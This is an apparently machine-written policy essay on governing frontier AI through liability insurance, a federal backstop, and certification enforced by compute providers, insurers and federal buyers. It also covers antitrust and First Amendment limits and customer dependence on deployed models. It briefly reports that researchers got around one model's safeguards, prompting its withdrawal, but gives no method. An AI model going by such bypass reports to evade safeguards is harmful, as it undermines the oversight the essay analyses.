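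His best argument for insuring only the smaller losses is that many precautions against them also reduce the larger ones. Containment that stops an agent from breaking into another company during a test would also help against a much more dangerous agent. This overlap is smaller for misuse, since a filter for false legal citations does nothing to prevent someone from designing a pathogen.

### A federal backstop

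CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a backstop, a government promise to pay losses above what private insurers can bear. It would come last, after a national incident database had shown which losses the market couldn't carry. In the version CSIS takes from Trout and colleagues, a developer's private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would pay the next layer, in the low tens of billions, and the government would pay only for losses above that.

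CSIS also wants licensed IVOs to supply insurers with evidence about AI systems. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, paid for the research.

Congress would have to define the trigger carefully. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses, and they did not settle until January 2024. A fault in a model would be even harder to define, because the damage could appear as thousands of small claims against companies in different industries.

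A free government backstop is a subsidy even if it never pays out. CSIS argues that such a backstop would cost nothing, which is true of cash payments. But developers and insurers would expect the government to step in, so they would hold less capital against disaster and might take more risk. Leung and colleagues compare six ways to handle a shared model failure and rate a government backstop the most likely to encourage carelessness. Trout and colleagues make a similar criticism of the federal terrorism insurance programme that Congress created after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

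### What Price-Anderson does to the incentive to be safe

Both Weil and CSIS point to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed because private insurers wouldn't cover the full risk of nuclear power. At first, insurers provided $60 million and the government promised up to $500 million more. Congress later replaced that promise, for large commercial reactors, with a fund that the industry pays into after an accident. The Act now runs to 2065, with these layers:

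| Layer | Who pays | Current amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The operator's private insurer | $500 million per site |
| Second | Every reactor operator, after an accident at any plant | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or nearly $16 billion in total |
| Above both | Nobody automatically; Congress must decide how to compensate victims | No fixed sum |

Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage. Insurance pays $500 million, and the owners of about 95 reactors share the remaining $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. Each operator therefore has a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. But the owner of the reactor that failed pays the same amount per reactor as its careful competitors, which is only 1 per cent of the damage. The Act limits the industry's liability to about $16 billion, so operators owe no compensation for damage above that.

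Operators did begin inspecting one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and serious incidents have since become much rarer. Trout and colleagues attribute this to operators seeing how much they could lose on their own damaged plants. In response, operators set up a safety institute and a mutual insurer that charged lower premiums for good results. The improvement is therefore better evidence for making companies bear their own losses than for the shared fund.

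A fund for frontier AI would have far fewer members. If five developers shared a $20 billion layer equally, each could owe $4 billion after a disaster at any one of them. The developer at fault would pay 20 per cent of that layer instead of about 1 per cent, and its rivals would have a strong reason to demand proof of its safety. Congress could strengthen the incentive by charging the developer at fault a larger share, and by charging every developer a yearly fee for the federal layer, with higher fees for riskier models. Developers outside the fund, including foreign companies that release their weights, would contribute nothing unless lawmakers found a way to include them.

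Price-Anderson has also always worked alongside safety regulation. An operator needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a reactor, and the commission can shut down a plant it considers unsafe. A similar backstop for AI, without a required licence or certificate, would limit developers' liability without giving a regulator the power to shut them down.

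## How the levers would act together on an uncertified model

In a hypothetical scheme, a recognised body certifies frontier models and keeps a public register of those that pass. The large compute providers forbid customers to offer uncertified frontier models to the public, federal contracts require a certificate, and insurers cover only certified models. None of these rules exists today.

Calder, a hypothetical developer, rents most of its computing power from one large cloud provider and sells to businesses and federal agencies. It releases a new frontier model without getting it certified. Certification would have taken four months, and Calder expects to earn an extra $1 billion by skipping it.

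### From release to appeal

The gatekeepers learn of the release when Calder announces it, and the register shows them that the model has no certificate. They would find it much harder to catch a developer that quietly changed a certified model. Each gatekeeper then follows its own contract:

| Gatekeeper | First step | When it takes effect | Who hears a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Tells Calder that its policy doesn't cover the model | Monday | An arbitrator or court |
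| Compute provider | Gives two business days' notice, then suspends the accounts serving the model | Thursday | An independent reviewer, within five business days |
| Federal agencies | Stop using the model, and consider ending the contract or debarring Calder | Within days for the first step, months for debarment | For a terminated contract, a contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims |
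| Business customers | Check whether their own contracts and insurance allow the model | Over several weeks | The ordinary courts |

The insurer's condition takes effect fastest because it doesn't require anyone to make a decision. But Calder may barely notice it until a customer asks for proof of cover or someone sues.

The compute provider can do more immediate damage, but its job is harder because Calder never gave it a list of the accounts running the model. The provider has to ask for one. If Calder refuses, the provider must either let the model run or suspend every account large enough to serve it, including accounts for unrelated products.

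Calder might claim that the model falls below the threshold for a frontier model and needs no certificate. A single appeal body should settle that dispute, with a ruling that binds every gatekeeper. Otherwise, Calder could win against its compute provider and lose against its insurer on the same facts. If Calder instead complains that the provider suspended the wrong account, the reviewer named in its contract with the provider can settle the matter.

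### What the refusals would cost Calder

Before the release, Calder can compare its expected gain with the expected cost of being refused:

Expected cost = the sum, over all levers, of p × (1 − s) × V

V is the business at stake, measured in profit to allow comparison with the $1 billion gain. p is the chance that the gatekeeper acts, and s is the share of the business that Calder could replace elsewhere. All the numbers below are invented.

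| Lever | V | p | s | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosting | $6 billion | 0.3 | 0.8 | $0.36 billion |
| Procurement | $0.3 billion | 0.9 | 0 | $0.27 billion |
| Insurance | $3 billion | 0.5 | 0.7 | $0.45 billion |
| Total | | | | $1.08 billion |

The provider is unlikely to act because it would lose a very large customer. If it did act, Calder could move most of its work to other providers. Federal agencies are likely to act, and Calder would then have no other way to sell to the federal government. The insurance row covers sales to customers that insist on an insured supplier, and some of those customers would accept cover from a less demanding insurer.

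The expected cost of $1.08 billion is slightly more than the gain, so Calder should wait for the certificate. If Calder had its own data centres, as some leading developers do, and could replace 95 per cent of the lost hosting, the cloud row would fall to $0.09 billion and the total to $0.81 billion. Calder would then release the model. The decision changes once Calder can replace about 84 per cent of the hosting, slightly more than in the original example.

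Adding the rows also overstates the cost, because Calder can't lose the same customer twice. Calder would lose $1.2 billion of hosted business if the provider acted and $0.9 billion of insured business if the insurer did. If the insured customers were all among the hosted ones, adding the rows would count the $0.9 billion twice whenever both acted. Both would act 15 per cent of the time if their decisions were independent, so correcting for the overlap would lower the total by 15 per cent of $0.9 billion, to about $0.95 billion, which is no longer enough to deter Calder.

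In practice the decisions wouldn't be independent. A provider that saw insurers withdraw might feel safer acting too, which would raise p. Calder might also value an early release at more than the profit, for example because it believed the first company to reach some capability would dominate the market. The formula is most useful for comparing ways to strengthen the system. In this example, stopping Calder from moving its work is the most powerful. If all the large providers refused together and s for hosting fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the cloud row would triple to $1.08 billion, enough to deter Calder even if the other two levers did nothing.

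### When gatekeepers may refuse together

American antitrust law makes that kind of joint refusal risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by considering whether the agreement helps or harms competition.

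A provider that decides alone faces little risk under this rule. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a buyer might reasonably put safety ahead of price, and that a seller might independently delay negotiating a price. But competitors may not agree to impose that choice on everyone.

The engineers' society had a code of ethics that stopped its 69,000 members from competing on price until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The trial court never examined whether this was true, and the justices held that it didn't need to. They called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". They reasoned that if safety were an excuse, makers of cars, drugs and aircraft components could all claim it, and that only Congress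 can grant such exemptions.

This ruling is a serious problem for developers that agree to slow down on the grounds that competition is dangerous. A shared certificate is easier to defend, because certified developers would still compete on price and quality, and customers would know more about what they were buying. The judgment also noted that courts had upheld some safety-related limits on how products are sold, if the limits didn't harm competition and mainly served to protect the public or shield the seller from liability. A certificate clause that a provider adopts on its own could fit that description, but a joint clause would fit less easily.

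The private enforcement system in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1941, was uncomfortably like the one facing Calder. The Guild's 176 dressmakers wanted to stop other companies from copying their designs, which no patent or copyright protected. The Guild registered designs, sent "shoppers" to inspect stores, ran tribunals and fined members that broke the rules. It used red cards to list shops that sold copies, and members refused to supply those shops. Allied textile makers sold only to dressmakers that supplied only cooperating shops, which was in effect a flow-down clause. About 12,000 retailers signed up, more than half of them because of threats.

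The Guild was powerful enough for those threats to work because in 1936 its members sold more than 60 per cent of American women's garments with a wholesale price of $10.75 or more. The justices described the scheme as an "extra-governmental agency" and upheld an order to stop it. They held that the Federal Trade Commission was right to refuse evidence that the scheme was reasonable. They added that the Guild's members couldn't lawfully have combined to suppress copying even if it had been unlawful in every state. A law that merely banned uncertified models might therefore not allow compute providers to enforce the ban together.

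The Guild's members were trying to destroy a competing business, and a court might be more lenient towards companies without that motive. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) explains when. About 100 office-supply shops ran a joint wholesaler and expelled one member without giving a reason or holding a hearing. The justices held that this wasn't automatically illegal, and that courts should normally presume harm only if the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. In the boycotts the Court had condemned outright, companies had generally cut a competitor off from something it needed. Often they dominated the market and had no plausible argument that the boycott made it work better.

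One of those cases, *Radiant Burners* (1961), is an especially close parallel to cloud computing. A maker of gas burners alleged that utilities wouldn't supply gas for its product because it lacked the gas industry's seal of approval, and that its competitors influenced the tests. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed.

The hyperscalers are in a weak position under these rulings because they control computing that developers need and also sell AI models that compete with those developers' models. Their best defence would be that an independent certificate helps customers judge quality. A court could well accept this as a reason to weigh the arrangement under the rule of reason, but the providers would have to go through an expensive lawsuit to find out.

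Insurers don't sell AI models, and Congress has exempted much of the insurance business from federal antitrust law where states regulate it. But the exemption doesn't cover boycotts, so insurers couldn't safely agree among themselves to refuse coverage to every uncertified developer.

Giving Calder a fair hearing wouldn't protect the gatekeepers either. The 1985 judgment states that if a joint refusal is illegal in itself, "no amount of procedural protection would save it".

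### Who writes the standard

Gatekeepers could avoid an explicit agreement if each chose to rely on the same outside standard. American electrical safety has worked this way for decades. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), testing laboratories such as UL normally won't certify electrical products that don't meet the code, and many insurers won't cover buildings that don't follow it. Many inspectors and contractors also won't use products outside the code.

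That reliance gives companies a reason to try to control the standard. In 1980 the code allowed steel tubing for electrical wires, and the company Indian Head wanted it to allow plastic tubing too. An expert panel approved the change, subject to a vote at the association's annual meeting. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, and paid more than $100,000 for their membership and attendance. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

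Indian Head sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million for sales it lost because the code influenced private buyers. Antitrust law triples such damages. The steel companies hadn't broken the association's rules, and the jury accepted that they acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. There were scientific grounds for concern about toxic fumes in fires. But the jury also found that the companies had subverted the association's process, and the justices ruled seven to two that lobbying a private standards body didn't give them the immunity that lobbying a legislature would have. The association approved plastic tubing for low buildings in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987.

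A frontier AI standard could go wrong in the same way. Leading developers might sincerely believe that releasing model weights is dangerous, and also stand to gain from a certificate that no open-weight model could get. The risk is plausible because the companies that signed the White House accord are already working out standards among themselves. The justices thought private safety standards could help competition if they were based on objective expert judgment and the process kept members with a financial interest from biasing the result. For AI, that would mean at least giving the final vote to people who aren't employed or paid by developers or compute providers, and publishing the evidence behind each requirement.

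### When officials press a gatekeeper

A government can avoid the problem of private agreement by asking each gatekeeper separately to drop Calder, but the First Amendment limits this approach if officials use it to punish speech.

Maria Vullo headed New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, accused her of forcing companies she supervised to stop doing business with it. On 30 May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA had plausibly claimed that she coerced those companies to punish or suppress the NRA's advocacy, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. The rule against such coercion goes back to *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), according to the judgment, extracted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA*.

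Officials may still try to persuade companies, but courts have to distinguish persuasion from coercion, as the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes. An official's purpose matters even when a company has broken the law. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Unanimous SCOTUS To States*, the justices accepted that Vullo could pursue breaches of insurance law, but "she cannot do so in order to punish or suppress the NRA's protected expression".

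The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) notes that the justices had to assume the NRA's allegations were true because a lower court had dismissed the case before trial. The ruling therefore didn't establish that Vullo had done what the NRA claimed. A federal appeals court dismissed the lawsuit again in 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. A developer could likewise establish an important principle and still lose its case.

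Suppose a Commerce Department official phones Calder's compute provider and suggests dropping the company. AWS's standard terms allow it to end a contract in response to a government request, so contract law might offer Calder no protection. Calder could invoke the First Amendment if it had publicly criticised the administration and could show that the official was retaliating. Its claim would be much weaker if the official cared only about the missing certificate, since releasing an untested product isn't obviously protected speech.

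Motive can be very hard to prove. For example, two courts reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. A published certificate requirement would make motive easier to prove. If officials acted against Calder but ignored another developer without a certificate, Calder would have evidence that safety wasn't the real reason. It would also protect an honest official, who could point to the register.

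### What a statute could change

Congress could remove much of this legal risk by making the certificate part of federal law. The law would have to name the bodies that can issue certificates, define which models need one and require a public register. Congress could choose a bad standard too, but voters and courts would have some control over that choice. Companies could lobby for the law together, because antitrust law protects joint efforts to obtain government action.

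The law could then require every large compute provider and every insurer of frontier developers to check the register before serving a model, and to refuse if it isn't there. Each provider would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its competitors, and the first to refuse Calder would no longer risk losing it to a less strict rival. In the formula, p would rise for cloud hosting and insurance. If both reached the 0.9 that procurement already has, and s didn't change, the expected cost to the version of Calder with its own data centres would be:

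- Cloud hosting: 0.9 × 0.05 × $6 billion = $0.27 billion
- Procurement: 0.9 × 1 × $0.3 billion = $0.27 billion
- Insurance: 0.9 × 0.3 × $3 billion = $0.81 billion
- Total: $1.35 billion

That would deter Calder, but mostly through insurance. A duty on cloud companies barely affects a developer that supplies its own computing, as Calder does, because it can't be expected to refuse service to itself. To reach such developers, the law would have to forbid them to offer uncertified models from their own data centres and give a regulator power to inspect and fine them. If p stayed at its original values, a 50 per cent chance of a moderate fine of $400 million would raise the total from $0.81 billion to $1.01 billion, just enough to outweigh the gain.

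Even if Congress can fine developers directly, it has reasons to use gatekeepers. A fine comes after an investigation, while a provider can suspend a model within days. Some developers may also have too little money to pay for the harm they cause. Aviation combines official penalties with private refusals for much the same reasons.

Gatekeepers would also need protection from lawsuits when they refuse a model in good faith. American law protects banks from customers' lawsuits over the suspicious transactions they report. A similar rule for AI could cover a provider that relied on the register, gave the required notice and suspended only the accounts serving the model. It shouldn't cover a provider that refused a certified model, or one that knew the register was wrong and used the mistake to shut out a competitor. Without these limits, a hyperscaler could use the safety law to favour its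 own models.

A provider needs this protection mainly against antitrust claims, because its contracts already limit what most customers can recover. Congress should make the exemption explicit, because courts are reluctant to assume that a regulatory law overrides antitrust law. The Supreme Court explained this in the 1985 stationers judgment when it discussed *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). In *Silver*, the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a nonmember securities dealer, without giving him a reason or a chance to respond. The Court accepted that federal securities law allowed the exchange to police its members, which could justify some boycotts, but not one carried out so unfairly. The stationers' wholesaler had no comparable legal authority to regulate its industry, so its failure to offer a hearing didn't matter in the same way.

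An AI law should therefore give developers the reasons for a refusal, access to the evidence and a quick hearing. The appeal body could have five business days to decide whether to restore service temporarily, and perhaps 30 days to make a full ruling, which could be appealed to a federal court. While it considered the case, the appeal body could stop new sales but let the model keep running for existing customers unless there was evidence of immediate danger.

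Someone should also compensate the developer when a model is wrongly found to be uncertified. If the certifying body left the model off the register by mistake, it is fairer for that body to pay than for a compute provider that relied on the register. The compensation would need a cap, or the body might hesitate to withdraw a certificate from a valuable model even with good evidence that it was unsafe.

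## Why refusal becomes harder once a model is widely used

A law of that kind could take years to pass, and developers will release many more models in the meantime. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the underlying problem the dilemma of control. A government can easily change a technology while it is new, but the need for change then "cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised worrying less about prediction and making decisions that people can later reverse.

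Testers find some of the dangers of frontier models before release or soon after it, so not knowing about them is only part of the problem. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards early enough for the US government to act three days after the launch. A gatekeeper may therefore learn of a fault while few customers depend on the model, but miss its best chance to intervene because no rule or contract requires it to act.

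### How customers and gatekeepers come to depend on a model

A business usually starts by writing a model's name into its software. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that replaced models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 94 per cent of cases, programmers had to edit the program's code, not just a settings file. A simple application needed a median of six new lines, one that searched a company's documents needed 155, and one built on a fine-tuned model (a model trained further on the customer's own data) needed nearly 700. Fine-tuned models required more work because the extra training doesn't carry over to a new model. Stored memory and each developer's own format for connecting tools also make it harder to switch, according to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026).

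IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* reported that Google's Gemini app has reached a billion users, and The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI* put ChatGPT at 800 million weekly users early in 2026. In a Zapier survey of business leaders, published by Business Wire, 27 per cent said they relied on AI for most or all of their operations, and 47 per cent said losing their main AI supplier would break at least one key business function. Zapier sells tools that connect different suppliers' products, so it benefits when companies worry about depending on one supplier.

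The time that government agencies needed to remove Claude in 2026 shows how much they depended on it. Some civilian agencies removed it in a few hours, while the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days.

A gatekeeper's income can also come to depend on the developer. Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI between July and September 2026, almost 11 per cent of its revenue, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). It had received $24.1 billion in the previous financial year. The money includes both a share of OpenAI's revenue and payments for cloud services, but Microsoft hasn't disclosed the split. If half was for cloud services, OpenAI would have accounted for about 15 per cent of Azure's $33.2 billion in sales. Microsoft also owned 24 per cent of OpenAI in September. Its stake in Anthropic contributed 33 cents of the $4.81 it earned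 per share between April and June, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026).

A provider that suspended a developer might lose less than these figures suggest, because other customers are waiting for the chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that customers use new AI capacity almost as fast as the company installs it. But a provider would find a very large long-term contract harder to replace. In January, OpenAI accounted for 45 per cent of Microsoft's $625 billion in signed commercial orders, The Decoder reported.

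Once a model is widely used, shutting it down hurts people who never chose it. Verint, a customer-service software company, runs a system that answers 5.3 million questions a month, mostly for call-centre staff who are helping a customer at the time. If the system lost its model, those customers would wait longer or get worse answers. Such harm could also matter in court. The judge in the Parler case saw no public interest in making AWS restore the service, but she might have decided differently about a model that hospitals were using.

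### What customers did when a model disappeared

The withdrawal of Fable 5 is the closest thing to a test of an emergency shutdown. Running sessions failed and new requests switched to a fallback, according to *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), from the news site The State of AI. Customers could turn to Anthropic's older models, which the order didn't affect. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find and then disable or reroute every internal tool that called Fable 5, including tools that adopt the newest model automatically.

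Little is publicly known about what the customers lost. The lack of reported disasters is mildly reassuring, but customers had only had three days to build on Fable 5. A suspension a year after release would be a much harder test.

Kim's study covers models that customers had used for longer. An estimated 82 per cent of replacements came after the old model's shutdown date. Of these late changes, 27 per cent came within a month and 55 per cent within three months. The 82 per cent figure overstates the disruption, because the researchers judged only 40 per cent of the late changes to be repairs to a working product. In many of the others, the programmers had planned the change and mentioned no failure. Still, these customers had more warning than Fable 5's, who had almost none.

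In about 8 per cent of the genuine replacements that the researchers checked by hand, the application had failed without anyone noticing because the software hid the error, for example by showing an apology or an empty result. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A gatekeeper that removes a dangerous model should therefore make sure that the customer's software gets a clear error message, or the removal could itself create a safety problem.

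### Whether customers can simply switch to a rival

Companies have more AI models to choose from than ever. In a survey by the investment firm a16z, 81 per cent of companies were using or testing at least three model families. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, examined traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many developers' models. The share handled by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 per cent in January 2026 to 23 per cent in July. If customers switch models that readily, withdrawing one looks tolerable.

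Verint's experience supports this view. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company replaced Claude 3 Haiku before Anthropic retired it. Verint compared 11 candidates on correct answers, refusals, style and speed, and chose Alibaba's Qwen3-32B for most of the work and an Amazon model for reading files. It expected the new service to be cheaper and at least as good. Its instructions for Claude worked about as well on the Amazon model as versions rewritten for that model.

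But Verint was replacing a model on a narrow task, had notice, and had staff who could test the alternatives. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service designed to make switching easy. Their use of the four companies' closed models grew nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, which suggests that much of the fall in the companies' share came from new traffic going elsewhere rather than old customers leaving. Zapier found that 89 per cent of executives thought they could change AI suppliers within four weeks, but 58 per cent of those who had tried said the move had failed or taken much more work than expected.

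In Kim's data, only 8 per cent of the replacements that named a new model went to a different company, partly because the old supplier usually offered a successor. A gatekeeper that refuses one model but leaves the developer's certified models available would therefore cause much less disruption than one that cuts off the whole developer, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

Rivals also need enough chips to take on the extra customers. If three developers each served a third of the market and one had to stop, the other two would need to increase their combined capacity by 50 per cent. Taboga notes that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing its Kimi K3 model in July because demand exceeded its capacity.

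The replacement model may be no safer. The Tech Portal reported Anthropic's claim that other models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same software weaknesses that the Fable 5 bypass exposed. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the fault, but the claim could be true, which is a good reason to test likely substitutes before withdrawing a model for a weakness they may share.

### Chemicals and aircraft that came before the rules

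The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 treated existing chemicals differently from new ones. Companies could keep selling an existing chemical without a review by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as EDF, an environmental group, explains. About 62,000 chemicals were on the market when the agency began reviews in 1979, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* found that in almost 18 years the EPA had reviewed about 2 per cent of them and issued rules to control only nine chemicals. Congress did not set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals until 2016, starting with ten.

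The EPA was also slow to review new chemicals, typically finishing within the 90-day review period less than 10 per cent of the time, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025). Slow reviews of new products can make an exemption for old ones more harmful, because the untested original stays on sale while a safer replacement awaits review. An AI certifier with too few staff could cause the same problem.

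Aviation regulators let a manufacturer follow some older rules when it changes an approved design, if meeting the newer ones would be impractical or add little to safety. The FAA first approved the Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX in 2017 as a change to that design, so the MAX didn't have to fully meet the latest rule on cockpit alerts. After two MAX crashes, Congress gave the FAA until December 2022 to stop approving airliners without modern alerts. Two versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval at the deadline, and airlines had ordered many of them. Congress exempted both, on the condition that the MAX fleet received other safety improvements.

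AI models have much shorter lives than aircraft or chemicals. Developers now typically retire a model after 6 to 12 months, according to trackers that Kim cites. Dividing the time each of these rules took by that lifespan shows how far behind a regulator could fall:

| Rule | Time it took | Equivalent in model lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits, from enactment to the first duty | About 17 months | 1.5 to 3 |
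| New international airworthiness standards, from adoption to the first aircraft types covered | At least 3 years | 3 to 6 |
| The Pentagon's cybersecurity certificate, from first version to general rollout | Almost 6 years | 6 to 12 |
| US chemicals law, from enactment to deadlines for existing chemicals | 40 years | 40 to 80 |

Fast turnover also makes an exemption for existing models less dangerous than the one for chemicals. Except for those with openly released weights, most exempt models would leave commercial service within about a year without a regulator's order.

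### Four ways to act in time

Certifying only new models would be the easiest rule to introduce, because no customer would lose a service it already had. But a developer could avoid certification by retraining an exempt model under the same name, much as Boeing kept changing the 737. The rule should therefore count a model as new if its capability increases substantially or its safeguards are weakened in any way.

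An alternative is to let developers release uncertified models with an expiry date. Kim's results help show how much warning customers would need. Doubling the notice period cut the odds of a late replacement by about 60 per cent. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a set of tools for building applications, 13 per cent of replacements were late, compared with 89 per cent for Anthropic's notices of roughly two to four months. With about six months' notice, the share of late replacements ranged from 59 to 97 per cent. The year's notice applied to a single product, and customers had to rewrite their code to leave it, which may have made them plan ahead.

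Many models last only about a year, so a regulator that gave a year's notice only after a problem appeared would achieve little. The expiry date should be set at release, so that customers know about it before they build on the model. For example, a developer could have two months to sell an uncertified model to new customers and four months before it had to stop serving the model altogether. The date would also have to be firm. Google published an earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash and later postponed the shutdown, and Kim found no rush to replace the model before either date. Congress's exemption for the MAX suggests that developers would lobby for extensions and get them more easily once customers depended on the model.

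Governments could also require customers to keep a substitute ready. This requirement makes sense for a hospital or an electricity company, but would be expensive for every small business that uses a chatbot. The customer should have to practise the switch, because having the right software isn't enough. Among the applications in Kim's study that had a layer of code for changing models, 70 per cent of replacements were still late. Verint's list of tests is a reasonable guide to what a practice run should check.

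Compute providers, insurers and government buyers could put conditional clauses into their contracts before any certificate exists. A cloud contract might require the developer to offer only certified models from the provider's servers, starting 12 months after a qualifying body begins certifying frontier models. The contract would have to define a qualifying body, for instance as one that is independent of developers, publishes its standard, gives a pass or fail, and keeps a public register. Otherwise a court might find the clause too vague to enforce.

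A developer has less reason to resist a certificate clause while its cost is distant and uncertain, and a provider has more bargaining power before the developer becomes one of its largest customers. But the provider could later waive the clause, when enforcing it would cost billions. Publishing the clause would help, because insurers and government buyers could then make their own contracts depend on the provider enforcing it. Waiting can also mean a long delay, because contracts can last for years. OpenAI's agreement with AWS runs for seven years from November 2025, so if it has no certificate clause, AWS may have no right to insist on one until late 2032.
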